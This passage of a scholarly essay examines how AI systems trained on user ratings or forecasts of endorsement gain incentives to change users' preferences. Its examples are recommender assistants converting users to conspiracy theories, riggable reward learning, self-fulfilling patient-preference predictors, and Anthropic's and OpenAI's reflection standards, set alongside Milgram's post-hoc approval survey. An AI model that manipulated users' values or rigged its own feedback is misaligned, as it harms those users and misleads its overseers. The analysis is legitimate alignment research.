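Still, some common methods resemble these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks with reinforcement learning comes close to real-time scoring, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. RLHF can look like final scoring, because a rater reads the whole answer before judging it, and by then the answer may have flattered or reassured them. This reading treats each fragment of text as a separate step, and Carroll and colleagues admit that it stretches the idea of preference change somewhat. If the whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks short-sighted. The hindsight ratings in RLHS are also given at the end, though the customer's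 requirement stayed fixed in that study.

### Eight answers to the question of whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what an assistant would do under each for Bob, who starts out unconverted, and for Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

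| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Show theories, given three or more steps | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show theories | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Leave alone | Encourage |
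| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave alone | Leave alone |

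Under *initial reward*, the assistant serves only the values Bob had at the start. It then has no incentive to change his values as an end in itself, but it also keeps him as he was. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the assistant will keep showing him theories, and if he starts to lose interest it will steer him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

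They also imagine lock-in in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A player enjoys delivering finished dishes and has no interest in putting onions in pots, but comes to enjoy whatever he does. Using a single onion would move him halfway to liking onions. An assistant that serves his initial tastes therefore has a reason to block him from the onions, even when using one would raise the team's score. Each dish needs three onions and only one plate, so he would have more to enjoy if he liked onions. With real-time scoring, the assistant would therefore block the plates instead, until he gave up and learned to like onions.

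Derek's case shows that initial reward can also push people away from the values it serves. The assistant encourages him because he wants to be a poet, but becoming one turns him into someone who hates it. He then rates each step at −10, and the assistant keeps encouraging him. It is easy to construct examples where the later misery is arbitrarily bad. It's less clear that Derek has been wronged, because he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and some people would think an assistant should help him do that. But he may not have foreseen that he would want to stop, and initial reward gives no weight to that later wish.

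*Natural shifts reward* avoids fixing people's values in place, because it uses the values they would have developed without the assistant. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the assistant still encourages him. The objective also doesn't reward helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, which is much of the point of a tutor or a therapist. *Constrained real-time reward* requires the person's development to stay exactly as it would have been without the assistant, which in most of the examples leaves the assistant with nothing to do.

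*Myopic reward* protects the original Bob because one step is too short for the assistant to gain from converting him. A longer horizon generally gives slow influence more time to make up for what it loses at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two sets of values, where the effects of the assistant's actions are certain and the change is permanent. If the best possible long-run average rating is higher after the change than without it, every policy that is best under real-time scoring makes the change when the horizon is long enough.

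Short horizons also have problems. Clickbait earns a click now but disillusions the reader later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A system can also be less short-sighted than it appears. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by the viewing time it predicted for the whole session. If a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the results of its own recommendations, the system's policy can, under ideal conditions, approach that of a system that plans far ahead.

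*Privileged reward*, which serves one chosen version of the person, works if the developer picks the right version. Proposals to follow what people would want under ideal reflection, such as coherent extrapolated volition, are examples of this approach. Even with the right version, the policy that serves it may turn the person into someone else, as Derek's does.

### Asking every version of the person

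The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is the researchers' own. It requires a policy $\pi$ to be at least as good as inaction in the eyes of every version of the person that the assistant could bring about:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the total rating that version $\theta$ would expect to give, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. The rule generalises a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which requires a person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Pettigrew worried that the nudge itself might cause the later approval.

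The rule does allow some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who becomes a cook, the one who becomes a teacher and the one who stays undecided all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the assistant to push Taylor towards either career, but it doesn't determine which one.

In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction. The original Bob rates a showing 110 points below doing nothing, so any policy with even a small chance of one leaves him worse off by his own standards. The tired Diana blocks her nudge in the same way, because each version of a person has a veto. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it only with itself, even though the converted Bob would rate it at −100.

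The problem gets worse as assistants become more capable, because the versions of a person with a veto include everyone the assistant could turn them into, even if it never would. If an assistant could make Bob hate every kind of help, one possible Bob would object to all of it. Developers could leave out such remote versions, but then they would be deciding which versions of a person deserve a say. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is very cautious. They conclude that developers must choose between offering only help that no possible version of the person would object to, which risks doing very little, and making contestable judgements about which changes are acceptable.

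### Choosing whom to ask

An assistant can also get a favourable verdict by choosing who judges it, without changing anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to maximise while already trying to maximise it. One example is a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is easier and yields a reward of 10, while being a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child gets the higher reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, since the child really picks the career by picking the adviser.

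A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the average of what it expects to learn. This is not quite enough to make it safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess. Normally the agent gets a point if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the reward so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance that the final reward favours white is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps can get the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

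The safer property is to be *uninfluenceable*, which means that what the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment that its actions don't affect. The child's question would have this property if the parents were certain to agree, even if the child didn't know what they would say, because the answer would already be settled whichever parent the child asked.

The same distinction matters for anyone who checks whether people approve afterwards. A parent who asks about the piano lessons just after a successful recital, and never after a bad week of practice, has picked the version of the child that will say yes, without changing the child's values. To make the check uninfluenceable, whoever runs it has to decide in advance whom to ask and when.

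This is harder to do for Bob, because the assistant can change what it is trying to learn about. One could ask what Bob would have said if the assistant had left him alone, and Armstrong and colleagues offer a "counterfactual" method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. This stops the assistant from steering what it learns, but not from using what it learns harmfully. For example, Derek's original ambition is a settled fact, but an assistant that learns it perfectly can still talk him into a life he hates.

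### Forecasts that come true because someone acts on them

Forecasting has a similar weakness, because a forecaster can become more accurate by changing the world to fit its predictions as well as by improving them. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* applies this to patient preference predictors, proposed models that would estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would want. Sharadin imagines a hospital whose model, Happy Patient, predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The patient says she prefers surgery. The doctor, worried about the model's accuracy score, offers to show her pictures of surgical mishaps, which could make the prediction correct by changing her preference.

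No doctor should do that, but a model could have a similar effect without any doctor intending it. Telling people what they supposedly prefer may change what they prefer. Recommender systems already work this way to some extent. The system predicts that you like a kind of song and plays you more of it, and you come to like it more. Standard training rewards accuracy however the model achieves it. Sharadin accepts that some influence is unavoidable if anyone uses the predictions, but objects to shaping patients' preferences as a means to accuracy. He argues that research involving patients shouldn't begin until developers can show that a model has no incentive to do this, and he knows of no way to show it.

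The worry seems weaker for a model that learned once from old records, because its predictions can't change those records. It is stronger if developers keep retraining or selecting models on patients who have seen the predictions or received care based on them. It is also unclear how a prediction would influence an unconscious patient, who can't read it.

Endorsement forecasts can make themselves true more directly, because the forecast leads to an act and the act can produce the approval. Suppose one treatment changes patients so that 95% of them approve of it afterwards, and another leaves their values alone and wins the approval of 60%. A forecaster who always predicts approval will score higher on accuracy if doctors use the first treatment. In Bob's case, the forecast "he will endorse this" is correct every time someone acts on it. A follow-up survey would show no error, even though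 the original Bob would still object.

### Constructive Alignment

More recent work tries to allow some influence without allowing all of it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They would have an assistant improve its estimate of a person's well-being subject to limits on how it may change that person:

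- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person shouldn't be too dissatisfied with the whole history when they look back from the end.
- *Bounded influence*: it shouldn't move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
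- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" is closer to later endorsement as used here. It depends on the person's final preferences, as the final reward objective does, and doesn't require informed or careful thought. The converted Bob easily meets this standard, so any protection for the original Bob has to come from the other limits.

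Showing him the conspiracy theories breaks the epistemic integrity limit if they are false and shape what he wants, whereas the trainer can nudge Diana without telling her anything untrue. This is progress in telling apart two cases that look identical, and it is possible because Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately from preferences. The limit doesn't help with a conversion that changes only values, because they confine it to factual error and exclude moral disagreement.

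For conversions of that sort the main safeguard is bounded influence. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the person's expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

They cap both this distance at each step and its total. But the measure compares averages. If 0 stands for the original Bob and 1 for the converted one, a one-in-ten chance of converting him completely counts as a distance of 0.1, the same as moving him a tenth of the way for certain. Under a limit of 0.1, a policy applied to a million people like Bob could convert 100,000 of them. An assistant that sent people to opposite political extremes with equal probability might register no distance at all. Comparing the full range of outcomes would probably fix this.

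The choice of baseline is harder to fix. If change is measured against inaction, a tight cap protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, and a loose cap lets the assistant change them both. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for an educational assistant, and a human trainer might be a suitable baseline for Diana. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. But choosing a baseline means deciding how much change is acceptable in that setting, which is the contestable judgement that Carroll and colleagues said developers would have to make. Kanwal and Tran, who presented the proposal at a workshop in January 2026, don't claim to avoid that judgement. They call their framework incomplete and leave open the distance measure, the caps and the baseline. They report no test of the framework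 on a working system.

*Constructive Alignment* is mostly about individuals. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the complaint about fixed targets to whole societies, whose values also drift between generations or shift abruptly with circumstances. It also criticises personalisation, because an assistant that adapts to a user's current preferences still treats them as its target. A baseline would be harder to find for a whole society. If most of a population used the same assistant, there might be no comparable group left to show how its values would have developed without it.

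## Standards that appeal to what a user would endorse on reflection

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published standards for how far their chatbots may influence people and how far people may come to depend on them, and both standards refer to what a user would think on reflection. Anthropic uses a forecast of what the user would endorse to judge whether their reliance on a chatbot is acceptable, while OpenAI mostly treats such a forecast as a reason to raise something with the user.

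### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about how the chatbot Claude should behave, which Anthropic uses in training it, states, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and can rely on Claude without any problem. It's different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

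The sentence comes from a warning against sycophancy and against encouraging people to use Claude more than is good for them. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to. But Askell and colleagues also worry about paternalism. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to fix it the user's way. It shouldn't assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is ambiguous.

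This is a milder use of a forecast than the piano parent's, because the programmer asked for the code and the forecast only adds a condition. Claude would be acting like the parent if it refused to write the code and taught her to program instead, because it expected her to thank it later. The passages on autonomy seem to rule that out unless she has asked to learn.

What a user would endorse on reflection can also differ from what the user later says. Suppose a man talks to Claude every evening about his divorce, and after six months he says it has been the best thing in his life. A good forecast of his approval would have predicted this. The constitution's standard concerns what he would think if he noticed, for example, that he had stopped calling his two closest friends, and considered carefully whether he minded. He may never do that. A user can also come to regret reliance that met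 the standard. Suppose a woman gets a script from Claude, decides a year later to become a programmer, and wishes that Claude had made her write the script herself. Her regret doesn't show that the reliance was unacceptable, because she might well have approved of it if she had thought carefully at the time.

The answer could be different if the woman is assumed to know about the career change when she reflects. The standard doesn't specify how much she knows, or whether the divorced man reflects with the values he had before the first conversation or those he has after six months of them. Carroll and colleagues' privileged reward objective requires a developer to choose one version of the person, whereas this standard leaves Claude to choose in each case.

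Askell and colleagues use another hypothetical test to define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. They also rule out white lies, even about whether one likes a present, so predicting that someone would be grateful for a comforting lie doesn't justify telling it, though the definition alone might. They separately forbid manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. This helps the reliance standard, because a chatbot that isn't allowed to manipulate people has fewer ways to produce the endorsement it predicts.

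### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the models have to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. One of the five values in the new version is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

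*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage closest to Anthropic's standard. The passage describes two ways a model can fail. A model that follows instructions literally, or aims at immediate approval, is no use in cases the user didn't foresee. A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. GPT should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. If someone might regret sending an angry email, for example, GPT can point this out and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

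The user still decides whether to send the email, but only after at least a few seconds of reflection. GPT also learns a little about its forecast, but if she sends the email anyway, it can't easily tell whether the forecast was wrong or she was too angry to reflect. The wording of the reminder also matters. Sugden's patient approved of his operation under one description and regretted it under another, and "are you sure you want to burn this bridge?" will similarly get a different answer from "shall I send it?"

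Asking is also impractical when decisions are small and frequent. Few users would want an assistant to check, before writing each line of code, whether they would rather learn to write it themselves. The assistant has to guess, and under a rule like Anthropic's, it guesses what the user would endorse on reflection.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains that several considerations already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so they teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these, since a reminder is a small interruption that the user can ignore. A harder case would be someone who wants GPT to write every message she sends to her husband. Both documents also describe what the companies are aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed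 models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and colleagues likewise say that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Ideal advisers and extrapolated volition

Philosophers had this idea long before chatbots existed. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and could fully imagine them. Later versions, known as *ideal-adviser theories*, distinguish the fully informed adviser from the person being advised. In Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed and clear-thinking Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Lonnie-Plus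 may not be thirsty himself, so the standard is what he would want for himself if he were in Lonnie's position.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, brought a similar idea into the field in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and must choose one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B.

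Under the Model Spec, GPT would presumably tell Fred where the diamond is and let him choose again. That's clearly better when one sentence is enough to inform him. Yudkowsky was more concerned with wishes that take longer to explain, and he used *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The greater the distance, the harder it is for Fred to check what someone else says he would want.

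Asking what a user would endorse on reflection is meant to discount approval that rests on error or manipulation, such as the approval of the child who doesn't know about the casino, or of the converted Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. Like hindsight, this standard gives much less protection to someone who has been talked into new values without being told anything false, because he would use those values when he reflects.

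### Three objections to idealising

David Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a fully informed, idealised person would need to know what different lives are like from the inside to compare them, and that one mind can't hold all these experiences at once. Living an Amish life, for example, may involve not knowing what other lives are like. If she tries the lives one after another instead, each may change how she reacts to the next, so her verdict may depend on the order. Similarly, someone who reads about loneliness and then about the benefits of AI companions might reach a different view of her own chatbot use from someone who reads the same material in reverse.

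A defender can reply that a standard for chatbots only has to settle small questions, such as whether this person minds not learning to write this script, without ranking whole lives. Almost any sensible way of reflecting will give the same answer to such a question. Where different ways of reflecting give different answers, the assistant can treat the standard as giving no answer and leave the matter to the user, much as Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where extrapolated wishes agree. I think this reply works for the script, but the standard may give no answer for the man who talks to Claude every evening, which is exactly the sort of case it was supposed to settle.

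In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions the authority of the fully informed self. Someone who had absorbed everything there is to know about all her possible lives would have a very different character from the woman she is supposed to advise, and it's not obvious why the actual woman should care what someone so different wants for her. In Sobel's version, the idealised self sees the actual person's life roughly as we might see our own future after a severe brain injury, and might even think the actual person would be better off dead.

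Railton's distinction helps a little, because Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want if he were going to be Lonnie. But it doesn't remove Sobel's worry about how Lonnie's life would look to such an adviser. Rosati herself suggested a better answer in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). She required that the actual person, when awake, calm and not making gross errors, would care about what they would want under the idealised conditions. This ties the adviser's authority to the person's own ordinary judgement. In practice it favours small idealisations, because most people would take advice from a version of themselves who had slept well and read the contract, but far fewer would take it from one who had lived a thousand lives.

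The third objection is that someone has to choose how to idealise the user. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, later a lead author of Claude's constitution, argued that there are many ways to idealise a person and that none is obviously the correct one. Asking the idealised self to choose the procedure is circular, because we need a procedure to determine who that self is. Carlsmith also found something too passive in waiting to discover what another version of oneself would value, when at some point a person may simply have to decide.

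People already distrust decisions they made when drunk, exhausted or flattered, and a user could say under which conditions she trusts her own judgement. She might tell an assistant to remind her of her savings goal before any large purchase and otherwise to leave her alone. Carlsmith's view allows this, because he accepts that a person may choose to give weight to what an idealised version of herself would think. The choice is then hers, and nobody needs to prove that it was the only correct one.

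Most users will never give such instructions, so the developer's defaults will apply to them. Anthropic earns money when people use Claude, so it has an interest in assuming that users would, on reflection, approve of relying on Claude. Askell and colleagues say they don't want Claude to maximise engagement, and outsiders can criticise the standard because it is published. But nobody can learn from either fact what the divorced man would think on reflection.

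### Whether anyone can check the forecast

If a user never reflects, nobody can observe what they would have endorsed. The closest substitute is to give people relevant information and time, then ask them. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did part of this in *LLMs as Oracles* by showing participants an analysis of their own chatbot histories. Participants were often unaware of how much they had handed personal judgements over to AI, and expressed dissatisfaction once they saw it. This is at least evidence that what people accept without reflection can differ from what they endorse once informed.

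People's answers are not very steady even when they have received no new information. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Participants could complete up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients sometimes swapping sides. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

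When participants were asked repeatedly which patient should get a kidney in the same comparison, they departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. The rate was lowest when nearly all the features favoured one patient. Someone who saw a comparison six times and tossed a coin each time would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time, so 20% is more than half the rate expected from random choice.

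Users' inconsistency limits how accurate any forecast of their answers can appear. Suppose a user gives her usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time. A forecaster who knows that usual answer perfectly will still seem wrong in one check out of five. Asking her five times and taking the majority would raise the apparent accuracy to 94%, if her lapses are independent, but very few companies will ask anyone the same question five times.

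Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. They compared the 147 people who were steadiest in their answers and in how they seemed to weigh the features with the 153 who were least steady on both counts. When each model was trained on one person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group. For a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. The researchers also tested models trained on one session against later sessions. In the unsteady group, the rise in errors over time was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons and just short of significant in the fourth (p = 0.06). The rise was smaller for everyone else. So the evidence that forecasts become less accurate within days mostly concerns people whose answers were already hard to predict.

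In this study, people who took longer over the repeated comparisons were slightly less consistent, even after allowing for how difficult they found each one. People who were torn probably took longer, so this doesn't show that thinking makes people inconsistent. But it is a reason not to assume that a careful person must have a settled answer for someone to predict.

Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which changes were improvements. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The record of choices looks the same either way, so the researchers conclude that people's reasons need to be collected as well. The participants were members of the public judging invented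 patients over a few days. People might be steadier when deciding about their own lives, or might change much more over several years.

A more direct test for a standard like Anthropic's would be to give randomly assigned groups of users the same facts and arguments about their reliance on a chatbot, in different orders, and ask them some days later whether they endorse that reliance. If the groups largely agreed, there would be a fairly stable judgment to forecast. If their answers depended mostly on which argument came first, better forecasting wouldn't help, and the developer would in effect be choosing the answer by choosing the order.

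## Milgram's participants and the psychology of approving afterwards

In July 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram wrote to about 800 people who had taken part in his obedience experiments. He told them how he had deceived them and why, and asked whether they were glad to have taken part. Most said they were, and he later used their answers to defend what he had done. But everyone got the same facts and the same argument, so we can't know how they would have answered without the argument.

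*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment, in which forty men came to a Yale laboratory for what they thought was a study of learning. Each had to shock another man for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine that went to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Whenever a participant balked, the experimenter told him to go on, and 26 of the 40 continued to the last switch. Over the next ten months Milgram ran about two dozen variations. Many participants were badly upset, and Milgram wrote that one turned into a "twitching, stuttering wreck".

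### Baumrind's criticism and Milgram's reply

The psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked the experiment the following year in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), arguing that volunteers have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist they are dealing with. She thought the experiment could damage participants' self-image and their later trust in authority. She also doubted that a friendly talk at the end could undo the experience.

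In his reply, *Issues in the Study of Obedience* (1964), Milgram said that the extreme tension was unexpected. According to Russell's *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (2024), this was untrue, because Milgram had predicted "extreme tension" in a funding proposal of January 1961, months before the official experiments began. Milgram also suggested that his results bothered people more than his methods did, since nobody would have objected if every participant had stopped at the first sign of discomfort. That may be so, but there would then also have been much less distress to object to.

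The third point, which Milgram relied on more and more, was that the participants approved. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, he called their acceptance the central moral justification for the procedure and the main warrant for continuing it. The dates cast doubt on the second claim. Russell dates the end of data collection to 27 May 1962, and the questionnaire went out only after that. Milgram could have relied on what participants told him in the laboratory, but most of them didn't yet know what the experiment was.

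Asking participants for informed consent would reveal the deception, so in *Subject Reaction* (1977) Milgram proposed describing the experiment to other people beforehand and asking whether they would find it acceptable to take part. If they would, the experimenter has what he called "presumptive consent", a forecast of participants' endorsement based on a poll. His own work suggests a problem with this method, because the psychiatrists and laypeople he asked to predict the results expected almost everyone to stop well before the end. People polled this way would be judging a much milder experience than the one many participants had.

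### Who was glad

The key item in the questionnaire began, "Now that I have read the report, and all things considered". Milgram's 1964 reply gave these results, in percentages:

| | Stopped early | Gave every shock | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very glad to have been in the experiment | 40.0 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| Glad | 43.8 | 35.7 | 40.2 |
| Neither sorry nor glad | 15.3 | 14.8 | 15.1 |
| Sorry | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
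| Very sorry | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

So about 84% were glad and 1.3% were sorry. Milgram also reported that 74% said they had learned something of personal importance.

Milgram gave the response rate as 92%. The Independent, reporting on later work in the Yale archive, gives 659 replies from 800 volunteers, or 82%. Some replies may have gone missing over the years. The difference matters little, because even if nobody who failed to reply was glad to have taken part, between 69% and 77% of all participants were.

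The wording matters more, because the item measures whether participants were glad about the outcome. A man can be glad he took part, because he learned something about himself, and still think Milgram was wrong to lie to him. Later endorsement would require him to think the decision to deceive people was right, and no item in the table measures that.

Nearly the same share of each group was glad, 83.8% and 83.5%. One group had learned that they would defy an experimenter, and the other that they would go on shocking a man who seemed to be in pain. If gladness depended mainly on what happened in the laboratory, we would expect these figures to differ more. The match could be a coincidence, or much of the gladness may have come from something the groups shared, such as the report.

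### What the participants had been told

The writer and psychologist Gina Perry spent four years studying the Yale archive and interviewing Milgram's former participants. She found that roughly 600 people, about three-quarters of the total, left believing that they had shocked a man, according to the summary of her findings in *Coverage of recent criticisms of Milgram's obedience experiments* (Griggs and Whitehead, 2015). Most learned the full story only from the report that came with the questionnaire, in some cases almost a year later. Milgram's 1963 article had described a "friendly reconciliation" between participant and victim after each session, under a heading that included the word "dehoax". Most readers took this to mean that he told everyone the truth straight after the session, and the Open University still teaches it that way.

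The staff apparently told most of them a second untruth. They said that the machine was built for mice and small rats, so labels such as "danger" didn't apply to people, and that the man hadn't been in as much pain as he seemed. Milgram was afraid that word would get round New Haven if he admitted the shocks were fake. At least one participant wasn't reassured and checked newspaper obituaries to see whether the man had died.

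Relief may therefore account for some of the gladness. A participant who had wondered for months whether he had injured a stranger opened an envelope and learned that he hadn't. He had good reason to be pleased, but Milgram had caused the worry.

The same envelope held Milgram's case for the experiment. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015), in *'Happy to have been of service'*, read the participants' written comments and were struck by how happy people were to have taken part. They attribute this to the experimenter having persuaded people that they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. Participants read in the report, for example, that theirs were the first efforts to study obedience scientifically. In an interview for The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, Stephen Reicher said that participants were confused and even troubled until Milgram convinced them of the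 scientific benefit, and then they were content. One participant quoted in the same article disliked having to shock anyone but trusted the experimenter completely.

A defender of Milgram can reply that there is nothing underhand about giving people your reasons. The experiments did turn out to be important, and that is a good reason for participants to be glad they helped. But Milgram's own conduct was in question, and he wrote the only account of it that most participants had, then asked them to rate the experience. To find out how much his account affected their ratings, he would have had to send half of them only the bare facts.

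The average also combines people who had different experiences. Milgram said that more than three-quarters of his participants believed the shocks were real, but Perry points out that this figure included the 24% who had some doubts, and that only about half believed it fully. Someone who suspected a trick all along had less to forgive. A few participants reported serious harm. One wrote to Milgram that he had since had a mild heart attack, and that his doctor had told him to avoid any form of tension. Milgram never introduced medical screening, though several participants had raised it with him. If 1.3% of 659 people were sorry they took part, that's eight or nine people, and they aren't helped by other participants being glad.

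### Coming to like what one has done

Psychologists have found several reasons why people may approve of something afterwards even if it wasn't a good idea. The oldest explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. People reduce it by changing whichever thought is easiest to change. A Milgram participant who thinks of himself as decent, and knows that he shocked a screaming man for $4.50, can't change what he did, but he can come to think that it was worth doing.

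In the classic experiment, which Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on very dull tasks such as turning pegs. Some were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. Later, all the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't lied, −0.05 among those paid twenty dollars, and 1.35 among those paid one dollar. The usual interpretation is that twenty dollars is a good enough reason to tell a small lie and one dollar isn't, so the students paid one dollar brought their opinion closer to what they had said by deciding that they had rather enjoyed the tasks.

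A 2024 replication by David Vaidis and colleagues has cast some doubt on this theory. It repeated a later version of the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, and the researchers led some of them to feel that they had a free choice about it. The theory predicts that these students would shift their opinions more, because they had less excuse for what they wrote, but they didn't. Students who argued for higher fees did, however, end up more favourable to them than students who wrote about something neutral. The shift in attitude therefore looks real, which is mostly what a forecast of approval depends on, though the standard explanation for it is in some doubt.

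### Liking what can't be exchanged

People are poor at predicting how well they will adjust. They generally overestimate how strong and lasting their reaction to an event will be, an error Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call the *impact bias* in *Affective Forecasting*. One cause is that people don't anticipate how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, especially when it's bad.

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, suspected that people don't seriously begin this adjustment until they can't get out of a situation. In their example, someone bored by a date's conversation finds another person to date, while someone bored by a spouse's conversation comes to see how kind the spouse is.

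To test this, they ran a photography course at Harvard. Each of 64 students took twelve pictures, printed two that meant something to them, and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, while others had to decide for good. The researchers measured how much each student preferred the kept print to the other, before the choice and a few days after it. The preference grew more among those who couldn't swap (p = 0.03). Other students predicted that the chance to swap would make no difference to how they would feel. Only one of the students who could swap wanted to.

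The students knew before choosing whether the choice was final, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, a second experiment had sixty students rank nine art posters and choose either their third or their fourth favourite to take home. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those who were stuck with their poster had moved it up the ranking by an average of 0.71 places, while those who had a month to change their minds had moved theirs down by 0.07. Again, the students making predictions did not foresee this effect. When Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the one that allowed an exchange, which had left people less satisfied.

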